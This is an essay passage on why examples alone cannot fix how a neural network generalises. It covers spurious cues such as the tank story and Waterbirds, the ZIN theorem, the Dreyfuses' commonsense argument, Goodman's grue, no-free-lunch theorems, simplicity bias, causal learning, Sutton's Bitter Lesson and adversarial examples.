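Some newer methods use no group labels, even to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts them in a separate tier from methods that use the labels in training or only in validation. Kumar (2026) describes one such method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. He trains a network until it fits its training pictures, then alters each picture in a fixed way and checks whether the network's answer changes. Memorised answers change far more often than answers that follow a shared rule, so the pictures whose answers change are the likely exceptions to that rule. Rebalancing the training set on this basis raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% for DISC, another method that uses no group labels.

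Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that it is impossible in general to find the accidental cue from the pictures and labels alone.

For example, suppose somebody mixes 100 pictures from each of two places, half of them with tanks, and doesn't record where each was taken. A classifier can use shape or brightness, and each cue indicates the right label in 160 of the 200 pictures. Shape may be the stable cue, right in 80 pictures from each place, while brightness is right in 70 from the first and 90 from the second. Or brightness may be stable while shape varies. The table shows the counts for both cases.

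| Cues that indicate the right label | Shape stable: first place + second place | Brightness stable: first place + second place | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 + 72 | 56 + 72 | 128 |
| Only shape | 24 + 8 | 14 + 18 | 32 |
| Only brightness | 14 + 18 | 24 + 8 | 32 |
| Neither | 6 + 2 | 6 + 2 | 8 |

The mixed collection is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can reveal which cue is stable, and more pictures in the same proportions would not help. But at a third place where the unstable cue is right only 10% of the time, a classifier that used shape would score 80% if shape were stable and 10% if it were not. A record of where each picture was taken would identify the stable cue, because only that cue would be right 80% of the time at both places in the collection.

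Lin and colleagues call a feature stable if it directly causes the label. They prove that whenever data from several sources are mixed and the unstable features also occur with the label, a different set of stable features could have produced exactly the same pictures and labels.

An experiment with coloured digits confirmed the problem. In one version, shape determined the label in 75% of the pictures, and colour was the unstable cue. In the other, colour determined the label in 85%, and shape was the unstable cue. The mixed training data had the same proportions in both versions. In the test data, the unstable cue matched the correct label only 10% of the time.

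| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the groups from an ordinary network | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to early mistakes | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which receives the true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL worked on the first version but not the second. It assumes that an ordinary network will rely on the unstable cue, which was true only in the first version, so testing on that version alone would have hidden the problem. Invariant risk minimisation learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. It did well on both versions because the researchers supplied the source of each picture.

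Waterbirds is easier than these examples because only the background ever fails to match the label. The bird matches the label in every exception, so a method that finds the exceptions and gives them more weight will usually help. If both cues sometimes fail, some exceptions match one cue and some match the other, and if both cues always match the label, as in the tank story, there are no exceptions.

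Lin and colleagues' own method uses extra information that someone has recorded about each picture, such as its time or place. It searches for a way to use this information to divide the pictures into groups so that unstable cues vary as much as possible between them. It then penalises the network for using features whose link to the label changes from group to group. The information has to be relevant, since dates would not help if the cue varied only from place to place.

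The theorem shows that the pictures and labels alone cannot determine which cue a classifier should use, but it does not identify what else is needed. A record of the source can be enough, as can a person's choice of groups or augmentations. A preference built into the learner can also work, but only where the preferred cue is the stable one.

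## Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument that a network needs our commonsense

Lin and colleagues proved that pictures and labels alone cannot determine which cue a classifier should use, so something else has to. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had made a similar observation more than thirty years earlier, and they thought that people rely on commonsense for this. By commonsense they meant the everyday understanding that comes from having a body, needs and a culture, and that makes some similarities matter to us while we ignore others. They concluded that a network without it would not generalise as people do. They published three versions of the argument between 1988 and 1992, each with a different conclusion.

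### The steps of the argument

The Dreyfuses had first used the idea of commonsense against an older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for the computer to follow. In their view this approach stalled because nobody could write down everything a person understands simply by living in the world. Neural networks seemed to avoid the difficulty, since they learn from examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), suspected that it would return as soon as a network had to generalise. Put together from the three versions, their argument runs as follows:

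1. An intelligent network must generalise. Having learned an output for some examples, it must give the same output for further inputs of the same type.
2. Any set of examples fits more than one type. The tank pictures fit "wood with tanks", but they also fit "wood with shadows".
3. A network that gives an unexpected answer may therefore have generalised perfectly well, but by a different type from the one its designer had in mind.
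4. People mostly agree on the type because they have similar brains and bodies, the same basic needs and a common culture.
5. A designer can build the network so that it can learn only rules of a chosen kind. But then the intelligence is the designer's, and the network cannot adapt when another kind of rule becomes appropriate.
6. A network that is to generalise as we do must therefore share whatever makes people agree.

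Step 3 means that the tank detector did not malfunction. Hubert Dreyfus accepts this in his 1992 book, where he grants that detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks. He considers the hope that networks unlike our brains might find new generalisations and add to our knowledge, but he answers that we would not recognise them as knowledge. He writes that we normally see symmetric objects as similar because of our bodies. If a system treated mirror images as different, but grouped together all objects that had any red on them, we would call it stupid or unteachable. He compares such a system to the encyclopedia in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which sorts animals into kinds such as stray dogs, those belonging to the emperor, and those that look like flies from far away.

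Step 5 concerns the hypothesis space, the set of rules a learner is able to learn. Narrowing it helps, as with the convolutional design that would have kept a network from telling stars from moons by their position. The Dreyfuses object that the designer then rules out certain generalisations in advance. A network that could not use position would be unable to learn whether the top or the bottom lamp of a traffic light was lit if the lamps were all the same colour. They consider such restrictions harmless in toy problems, where everyone agrees on the reasonable answer, but argue that in everyday life much of human intelligence lies in generalising in whatever way suits the context.

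### How the conclusion changed

In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that a network must "perhaps" share the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections. They were more certain that it must have our needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can move and be injured, if it is to learn humanlike associations from its own experience. They did not require this of a network that learns associations specified by a trainer.

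In the 1992 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that a network "must" share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialisation, where they had earlier written "perhaps". They give no new reason for the change. They also leave out the discussion of the hypothesis space and add the tank story.

In the book, the story leads to the conclusion that a network must share "our commonsense understanding of the world". Two pages later, after the argument about the hypothesis space, the book repeats the sentence about the brain's size and architecture, with "perhaps" restored.

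Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject alone ten years later. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, put step 2 in its most general form: everything is similar to everything else, and different from it, in an indefinitely large number of ways. He then had to explain how people manage to generalise alike, and listed three constraints that come from having a human body:

- The structure of the brain limits how we can respond to what we perceive, and some of this structure seems to be in place before we learn anything.
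- The body affects what we encounter, in what order and how often. We notice things within reach early and often, so the ways in which we can grip them become an obvious source of similarity.
- Situations count as similar for us if the same response to them brings us closer to satisfaction.

Dreyfus suggested these constraints might be enough to explain why all people generalise in roughly the same way. A network without a body lacks them, so he thought the odds were "overwhelming" against it seeing the similarities we see.

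| Version | What the network has to share with us | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 article | The brain's size, architecture and initial connections | Perhaps |
| 1988 article | Our needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body | Must, if it is to learn from its own experience |
| 1992 article | The brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialisation | Must |
| 1992 book | Our commonsense understanding of the world | Must |
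| 1992 book, two pages later | The brain's size, architecture and initial connections | Perhaps |
| 2002 article | A body oriented and moving like ours, and emotional responses to success and failure | Overwhelming odds against a network without them |

Different evidence would refute each of these claims. A single network that generalised as we do without a brain like ours would refute the 1992 article. It would surprise someone who accepted the 2002 version, but wouldn't refute it. The book's main conclusion is the hardest to refute, because it leaves open how a network might come to share our understanding of the world. If a network could acquire that understanding without a body, the sentence about commonsense could be true even if the ones about needs and brains were false.

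### Networks that agree in training and differ afterwards

In the 1992 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus also doubted that networks would agree with one another about new cases. Human experts tend to agree, even though they learn from different cases in different orders. But a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all. Two networks that start from different weights, or learn by slightly different procedures, may therefore agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. "If no two nets generalize similarly", they wrote, there is little reason to trust any one of them. They also suspected that the success stories of the time came from researchers who had trained many networks and publicised the one that did best on some extra test cases.

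The tank detector with two cues shows how this can happen. If brightness always matches the label in training and is three times as large as the target cue, a detector with a weight of 1 on the target cue and 0 on brightness gives every training picture a score of 1 for the right label. A detector with a weight of 0 on the target cue and 1/3 on brightness gives the same scores. On a picture of a tank under cloud, the first detector scores +1 and the second −1.

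But training does not pick one of the possible detectors at random. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent always gave brightness three times the weight of the target cue. Shah and colleagues trained six networks of different sizes on one dataset, and all six relied on the same simple cue. The worry has some basis, because random starting weights can make a difference, but "differing completely" is too strong. If networks generalised in unrelated ways, shortcuts would be hard to predict, and researchers would not keep finding that standard networks rely on the same backgrounds and textures. In those experiments, the networks agreed fairly well with one another and less well with people.

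The Dreyfuses proposed a remedy based on their account of how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess learns rules about features such as control of the centre. With experience the player starts to see whole positions, and an expert sees the move without using the rules. They thought the rules still matter because students who learn the same rules have similar connections in their brains when they begin to learn from cases. Later experience changes these connections, but rarely so much that two experts respond in completely different ways. They argued that a network should likewise start with a conceptual grasp of the subject and only then learn from cases.

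The Dreyfuses admitted that nobody knew how to build a network with this conceptual grasp, which would have to be as rich as a human learner's. They thought that a chess concept such as "weakness on the king's side" probably has no definition, and that a player learns it by seeing many weak king's sides in different games. If so, a designer can't supply the concepts first, because the learner needs experience of cases to form them. The closest current practice is to train a network on a large general collection of pictures before it sees the ones for its task. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought that such training had helped their neural network ignore the tag on the horse pictures. Such a network starts its task already informed, as the Dreyfuses wanted, but its knowledge comes from more examples, not rules.

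In the same article, the Dreyfuses allowed that networks could become experts in isolated domains. They saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why a network should not succeed at chess, where biological needs and social behaviour play little part. This seems to conflict with their claim, a few pages earlier, that a network must have the brain's architecture and socialisation to share our sense of appropriate generalisation. The claim presumably covers only subjects in which our needs and customs determine which similarities count, and it isn't clear that recognising a tank is one of them. Hunger and fear of injury have no bearing on whether a shape behind a tree is a tank, though whether a burnt-out tank should count depends on what the army wants to know.

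The book applies the same exemption to backgammon, after a program had already succeeded at the game. The program had learned to play as well as a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and its success had surprised its designer. Hubert Dreyfus suggested in a note that accurate generalisation might not be essential in backgammon. He may be right, but if we take every success to show that the task didn't need real generalisation, no success can count against the argument.

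### Goodman and Wittgenstein

Philosophers had already discussed how examples can fit more than one type. In 1954 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so if the date is the end of this year, every one is also grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds first examined next year will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

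Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, read the riddle as a problem about describing induction. Even if we knew that past patterns would continue, we would not know which of the many patterns to extend.

Goodman's riddle supports the general claim that examples alone never suffice, while the tank story shows only that one particular set of examples was inadequate. One photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would have distinguished tanks from sunshine. But no emerald that anyone examines this year can distinguish green from grue, so a learner must already favour one of them.

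Goodman's own answer was that we extend, or "project", words with a long record of use in predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks. Hubert Dreyfus uses the same verb when he writes of a device that could not "project our practices to new situations". Both appeal to a community's established practices. But Goodman's answer does not mention bodies, and people could in principle give a network a record of how they have used their words.

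The other related philosophical discussion is Ludwig Wittgenstein's treatment of following a rule in the *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher asks a pupil to count up from 0 in twos. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The numbers he wrote earlier do not show that he is wrong. Explaining the rule in other words does not help either, because the pupil may also take those words in an unexpected way.

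Dreyfus and Dreyfus make the same point about intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. Such questions, they note, really have more than one possible answer. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, where n is the position in the sequence, and the next number is then 10. It also fits

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The added product is zero for the first four positions and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for the fifth, so the next number is 34. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant could give any next number.

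Wittgenstein thought that rules have a definite meaning because people react to training in similar ways and share customs of using them. The Dreyfuses adopted this view when they wrote that intelligence needs the goals an organism picks up from a culture. But the example of the pupil only partly supports their list of requirements. The pupil has a human brain, body and needs, and he still goes on differently. If anything corrects him, it is more training. The example supports the need for socialisation, but gives little evidence about whether something with a different body could respond to the same training.

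### Mitchell and the no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by counting. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples cannot go beyond those examples. Researchers now call whatever produces such a preference an inductive bias, and "bias" here implies no fault.

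An example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald shows why a learner needs one. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of porridge will be tasty from three features: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the person has tried six kinds and none was tasty. The other two kinds, A and B, could each be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. For each possibility, the table shows how many of the two kinds a learner would get wrong if it guessed that neither was tasty, and if it guessed that only B was.

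| What is true of A and B | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: only B is tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 wrong | 1 wrong |
| Only B is tasty | 1 wrong | 0 wrong |
| Only A is tasty | 1 wrong | 2 wrong |
| Both are tasty | 2 wrong | 1 wrong |
| Average | 1 wrong | 1 wrong |

A learner that keeps all four possibilities open and takes a majority vote among them gets a tie for each kind of bowl, because two possibilities make it tasty and two do not. This illustrates Mitchell's point. The bottom row shows the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. On average over all the possibilities, every learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong, however sensible its guesses are. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

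The theorem would help the Dreyfuses if it proved that a learner needs special knowledge of its subject. People often cite it as proof of this, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it shows much less. The average gives all four possibilities the same weight, which assumes that six bad bowls in a row tell us nothing about the seventh. Nobody could learn anything in a world like that, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert replied to critics that they had to justify any other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he had not justified his own, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for possible worlds to have probabilities of this kind.

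They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging, which is that for any learner that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. So every such learner has a bias, and no bias is right everywhere. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Both lists have an entry for every rule that could be the true one. In effect, a learner does well if it favours the rules that tend to be true where it is used, which doesn't require it to resemble a person.

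### From some bias to a human one

Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection to David Hume's argument about induction. In Sober's reading, Hume noticed that every inference from past to future requires an assumption, and concluded that they all require the same one, the uniformity of nature. This does not follow, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. It would be the same mistake to argue that every network needs our bias because every network needs some bias.

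The Dreyfuses conclude only that a network needs our commonsense if it is to generalise as we do. Such a network must agree with our judgements, more or less by definition, but the further claim that it must have whatever produces those judgements in us needs an argument. Dreyfus's three bodily constraints may well explain why people agree with one another, but that explanation does not rule out other ways of reaching the same answers. For example, a program that always chose the shortest formula would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, as people do, without needing a body or culture.

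Real networks seem to have something like a preference for short formulas. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Almost all the datasets that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over look like random noise, which no short program can produce. The chance that a program could save k bits on a random string is at most 2^(1−k), which is below one in a thousand for 11 bits. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal.

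Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks favour simple data in general, or only the kind their designers had in mind. They rearranged tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, as pictures and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned rules simple enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new cases. Language models also favoured simple sequences of numbers, even with random weights and no training. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds for a universal bias towards simplicity that should work for every problem with some structure.

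These results also weaken step 5. The Dreyfuses assumed that a designer guides a network by excluding rules. Goldblum and colleagues recommend a learner that excludes very few rules but prefers simple ones, and enough examples can override that preference. Such a network can generalise in ways its designer did not foresee.

A preference for simplicity would not have saved the tank detector, though. The guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use has this form:

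error on new cases ≤ error in training + √( (K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here K is the length in bits of the rule the network has learned, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose a rule that labels bright pictures "tank" takes 100 bits to write down and fits all 10,000 training pictures. With δ at 1%, the error on new cases is at most √((69.3 + 4.6) / 20,000), or about 6%. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training pictures, so it covers a held-out test but not pictures of tanks taken on cloudy days. Goldblum and colleagues set aside failures on other kinds of data as a separate matter. Favouring simple rules may even make these failures worse, because the accidental cue is often the simpler one, as it was in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

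The Dreyfuses are right that a general-purpose bias is not enough to make a network classify photos by tanks rather than sunshine, but that doesn't imply that whatever else is needed must be inside the network.

### The photographers had commonsense

The researchers in the Dreyfuses' story had human brains, bodies and upbringings, yet they let the weather correlate with the presence of tanks and didn't notice until the network failed. In a real case, Dietterich's students made much the same mistake with their insects and bubbles. Commonsense makes us see the tank and overlook the weather, which helps us find tanks but makes it harder to notice what else differs between two sets of photographs.

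The Dreyfuses could answer that commonsense would have protected a human in the network's place. Perhaps it would, but the comparison is unfair, because the network received two labelled sets of pictures and nothing to indicate that one label meant "tank". A person given the same pictures in two unmarked piles might also sort new ones by the weather, or might notice both differences and ask which one mattered. People do better at the army's task largely because somebody tells them what it is, so the network lacked an instruction as well as commonsense.

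Photographing tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather would also have helped. Brightness would not then have predicted the label, and a network that relied on it would have done badly in training. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds gave more than twice the worst-group accuracy of backgrounds that always matched the birds. Their network had no needs, culture or body, and nobody had made it more like a brain. This is hard to reconcile with the "must" in the 1992 article, at least for a narrow task such as telling waterbirds from landbirds.

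### Someone must know what to vary

The Dreyfuses' best reply is that Kirichenko and colleagues knew to vary the background. A photographer who wants to vary the conditions could vary the weather, the season, the time of day, the camera, the direction of view or the kind of tree, and the Dreyfuses argue in their book that there is no limit to the features that might be relevant. A learner can't start with all of them and discard the useless ones, and if it starts with a short list, there is no known method for deciding what to add.

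Having more facts also isn't enough to determine which ones are relevant. Hubert Dreyfus imagines a baseball manager who uses a computer full of statistics and sends in a substitute batter with a lower average than the man he replaces. The substitute wins the game, but the team's owner complains that the manager ignored the averages. The manager replies that the substitute does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. One has to know what sort of situation this is to know which statistic matters. Dreyfus argues that this requires recalling the relevant earlier situations, which already requires a sense of relevance.

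Randomising the order of work solves part of this problem, because it doesn't require a list of cues. But it affects only what varies within a collection. If every picture comes from the same wood, randomising won't prepare a detector for the desert. Someone has to decide how wide a range of places and seasons to cover, and whether to include wrecks and plywood decoys. Those decisions depend on what the detector is for, and people make them using the kind of understanding the Dreyfuses describe.

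This reply supports a different conclusion from the one in the table. It shows that commonsense has to enter somewhere in the making of a good classifier, but that it can enter through the people who choose the pictures. Hubert Dreyfus makes a similar point elsewhere in the book's introduction, where he writes that when a network learns from labelled examples, the person who decides which cases are good examples is the one "furnishing the intelligence". He means this as a criticism, but in making it he concedes that a network can benefit from human understanding without having any.

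The criticism is persuasive when conditions change. Such a network cannot recognise when what it has learned no longer applies, so a person has to notice the failure and supply new examples. Dreyfus's example is the oil crisis of 1973, after which even the human trainer might not have known the right answers. A tank detector moved from the forest to the desert depends on its makers in the same way, as does a pneumonia detector moved to another hospital. The 1988 article had come close to this distinction, since it required a humanlike body only for networks meant to learn from their own experience. The tank detector learned from labels that people had given it, so it was never a good example of that kind of network.

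## Other answers to what decides how a network generalises

The Dreyfuses thought that people generalise alike because they live human lives. Other writers agree that examples alone do not determine how a network generalises, but give different accounts of what else does. Some philosophers have also revised the Dreyfuses' answer.

| Position | What does the work of commonsense | Where a learner gets it |
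|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge | A basic grasp of objects, causes and other people's aims | Birth or very early learning |
| Causal structure | Knowing which links survive when something else changes | Experiments, comparison of several sources, or experts |
| Broad data and general methods | Whatever patterns work across many tasks | Learning |
| Unfamiliar patterns | Human commonsense is only one useful set of preferences | Evolution for people, training for networks |
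| Phenomenology | Practical understanding of a world in which things matter | Living in it |

### Early knowledge of objects and people

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguish two ways of learning. In pattern recognition, the learner looks for features shared by examples with the same label. In model building, the learner works out what caused the examples, and can then use that model to explain them, imagine alternatives and plan. Lake and colleagues think people mainly build models, starting from what they call "start-up software", abilities that infants show very early.

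One of these is intuitive physics, which includes infants' expectations that objects persist, are solid and hold together. Another is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer that the figure on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and can use this to work out which objects are good and which are bad. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue for a similar position in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019).

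Both abilities would help with the tank pictures. A learner that saw a forest as solid objects under changing light would at least treat the tank and the sunshine as separate things. It would still have to work out which one the label referred to. Intuitive psychology might help with that, since a learner that knew something about armies could guess why somebody had sorted the pictures.

The most direct opposition comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who lists space, objects and multiple agents in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) among the things designers should not build into a system, because their complexity is endless. But Lake and colleagues say their argument holds whether infants are born with these abilities or learn them, and that networks might acquire similar ones from earlier, related tasks, so they do not insist on building them in.

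Lake later provided evidence that networks can learn one of the abilities on his list, combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes how Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard network on a series of artificial tasks, each with its own hidden grammar for turning instructions into outputs. The network matched people's accuracy on new tasks and made similar errors, though it had no built-in rules for combining parts.

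Defenders of built-in rules reply that such a network succeeds by creating a system of symbols and rules inside itself. Millière answers that the mechanisms researchers have found are fuzzier than that, with parts only partly independent of one another. He leaves open whether these mechanisms resemble the ones in people. Another limit of the experiment, which he does not stress, is that the researchers designed the stream of tasks so that combining parts was the way to succeed. Their understanding therefore entered through the training examples, much as a careful photographer's would.

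Models can also use shortcuts to pass tests for these early abilities. Millière describes a 2023 claim that GPT-3, an early language model, understood false beliefs about as well as a nine-year-old. Another researcher made small changes to the test stories that didn't affect the reasoning required, and the model failed.

A network that had no knowledge of objects, causes or aims but still generalised as people do would be evidence against Lake and colleagues. To show that it had no such knowledge, researchers would have to examine its internal workings and find nothing that played the same role, because the network might have acquired the knowledge in training.

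### Links that survive an intervention

Lake and colleagues treat causal models as one ingredient of human learning. Researchers in causal representation learning give causes a larger role. They consider a cue good if its link to the label holds when somebody intervenes on something else. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) proposes dropping the usual assumption that new data come from the same source as the training data. It assumes instead that mostly the same causal mechanisms produce the new data, even though the data may look different.

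*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, states the principle as a formula. The probability of a whole situation is a product with one factor for each variable:

p(x₁, …, x_D) = Π p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. If someone sets a variable by hand, only that variable's factor changes.

Suppose that half of the army's pictures show tanks, and that the sun shines in 95% of the tank pictures and 5% of the others. A sunny picture then shows a tank 95% of the time. If a coin toss decided each day whether to put tanks in the wood, a sunny picture would show a tank only half the time, because the original link came from the photographers' schedule. The coin toss would not change how tanks look, so if a tank-like shape appears in 90% of pictures with tanks and 10% of those without, both figures would stay the same.

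However, a stable mechanism doesn't guarantee a reliable classifier. The tank produces the shape, but the classifier has to infer the tank from the shape, and the reliability of that inference depends on how common tanks are. If the shape appears in 90% of pictures with a tank and 10% of pictures without one, and half of all pictures contain a tank, then a picture with the shape has a 90% chance of containing a tank. If only one picture in 100 contains a tank, that chance falls to about 8%, because 0.9% of all pictures have the shape and a tank, while 9.9% have the shape but no tank.

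The harder problem is getting the causal knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* says that learning a full causal model is difficult without extensive supervision or knowledge of the subject. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* acknowledges that there is "no consensus on which aspects of the data reveal causal relations", and that a learner given images must first identify the variables from the pixels. So the proposal may still need human understanding, but at an earlier stage.

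One reply is that a learner doesn't need a full model. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) shows how to compare several datasets and find which hidden factors have shifted between them, without working out the whole causal structure. The method assumes that the relations are linear, but those in photographs are not. It also requires the datasets to have been kept separate. Lin and colleagues' method for finding stable cues similarly depended on recorded information.

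Another reply is to let the learner see the results of actions. *Causal Triplet* (2023) considers pairs of pictures from before and after an action, from which a system must name the action. It hypothesises that a system will cope better with new surroundings if it attends only to what the action changed. This brings the causal position closer to that of Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that having a body shapes which similarities we notice. An infant who pushes a cup is performing an intervention, but a simple robot arm can do the same, so the argument supports acting on the world more than having a human body.

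Causal knowledge also doesn't determine what a label means. Sunshine brightens a wood as reliably as a tank adds its shape to the scene. If sunshine and tanks always appeared together, a learner could tell the two causes apart perfectly and still not know which one the label referred to.

The position would be much weaker if networks trained on one undivided pool of photographs regularly learned to rely on the stable cues over the spurious ones. Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the worst case and ordinary photographs might be easier.

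### Broad data and general methods

Sutton argues from history against building in knowledge. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once looked for edges and simple solids, but modern networks have only convolution and a few invariances built in. In each case, Sutton writes, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and got in the way of methods that could use more computation.

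These examples support his claim about performance better than they support a claim about shortcuts. A trick that always wins at chess is good chess, because the rules define winning. But labels on photographs only stand in for what somebody wants, so a trick that always matches them may still be the wrong one.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that few simple tricks work for every class in an image dataset with 1,000 kinds of object from many places and cameras. For example, if brightness has two levels and all classes are equally common, a network using only brightness could classify every picture correctly with two classes, but at most two pictures in 1,000 with 1,000 classes. Guessing would get about one in 1,000 right. Branwen adds that a network has no separate part for tanks, so training on other classes tends to gradually remove a trick that works only for tanks.

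He cites a demonstration in which a standard network had trouble recognising a tank when its treads were hidden, but not when the sky was hidden. He also finds a 2011 comparison of datasets encouraging. A car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when tested on another collection, so it depended partly on the collection it was trained on, but it had also learned something about cars.

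One objection is that a network can learn a different shortcut for each class, such as flowers for bees, so it doesn't need one cue that works for all 1,000 classes. Several methods for finding shortcuts have shown that ImageNet classifiers do learn such links. Branwen could reply that he claimed only a tendency. Xiao and colleagues found a smaller background gap in networks trained on all of ImageNet, which fits such a tendency, but Stojnić and colleagues' results on camera traces suggest that a larger dataset doesn't always help.

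Sutton and Branwen both still accept some built-in preferences. Sutton makes an exception for convolution, and Branwen gives convolution's preference for edges over average brightness as one reason the tank failure is unlikely today. Branwen also points out that the brain inspired convolution, which bears on the Dreyfuses' demand for the brain's architecture. But a network that borrows one feature of the visual system is still far from sharing the brain's size, connections and upbringing.

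Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton resists this reading in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), saying that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He argues that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He expects them to be overtaken by systems that learn from experience, which try things, see what follows and adjust their actions to get more reward. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a talk in which he illustrated the difference with a video of an infant crawling and examining toys.

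Patel objects that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton grants that this is possible in principle, but says that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Patel also argues that people learn by imitation, since nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts the example, but considers such copying a small addition to trial and error.

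This puts Sutton closer to the Dreyfuses than the 2019 essay suggested. In 1988 they argued that a network must have needs and desires to learn from its own experience, and Sutton now says that a system without goals has no sense of better or worse. They disagree about how human those goals must be. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. The Dreyfuses relied on human culture to explain why people agree on what counts as similar.

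Branwen's position would be hard to defend if shortcuts stayed as strong in larger and more varied datasets. The test of Sutton's current view is whether, as computation grows, models built on human data keep their lead over systems that learn from experience.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that we would accept a network's strange generalisations as knowledge, even if they were legitimate. Research on adversarial examples has made this a practical concern. These are inputs designed to make a network give an answer that looks wrong to people. In a well-known case, a change too slight to see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

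Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace such errors to "non-robust features". These are patterns in the data that predict the label well, but that people can't make out and that small changes can reverse. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.
2. They altered pictures slightly so that the network gave a different answer, such as "cat" for a dog.
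3. They trained a second network only on the altered pictures, using the answers that looked wrong as labels.
4. They tested the second network on ordinary pictures that neither network had seen.

The second network labelled these reliably, though every label it had learned from would look wrong to a person. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that in one version only the non-robust features predicted the label, so nothing visible in the pictures could have helped. The researchers also made a training set without such features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

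Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, recounts the main dispute about this result. Eric Wallace objected that information had leaked from the first network, which learned from correct labels and then supplied the labels for the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information.

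The reply is convincing, but the experiment shows less about the features than the paper's title suggests. It used a held-out test, which a network can also pass by relying on accidental cues, so some non-robust features could be accidental cues too faint for people to see.

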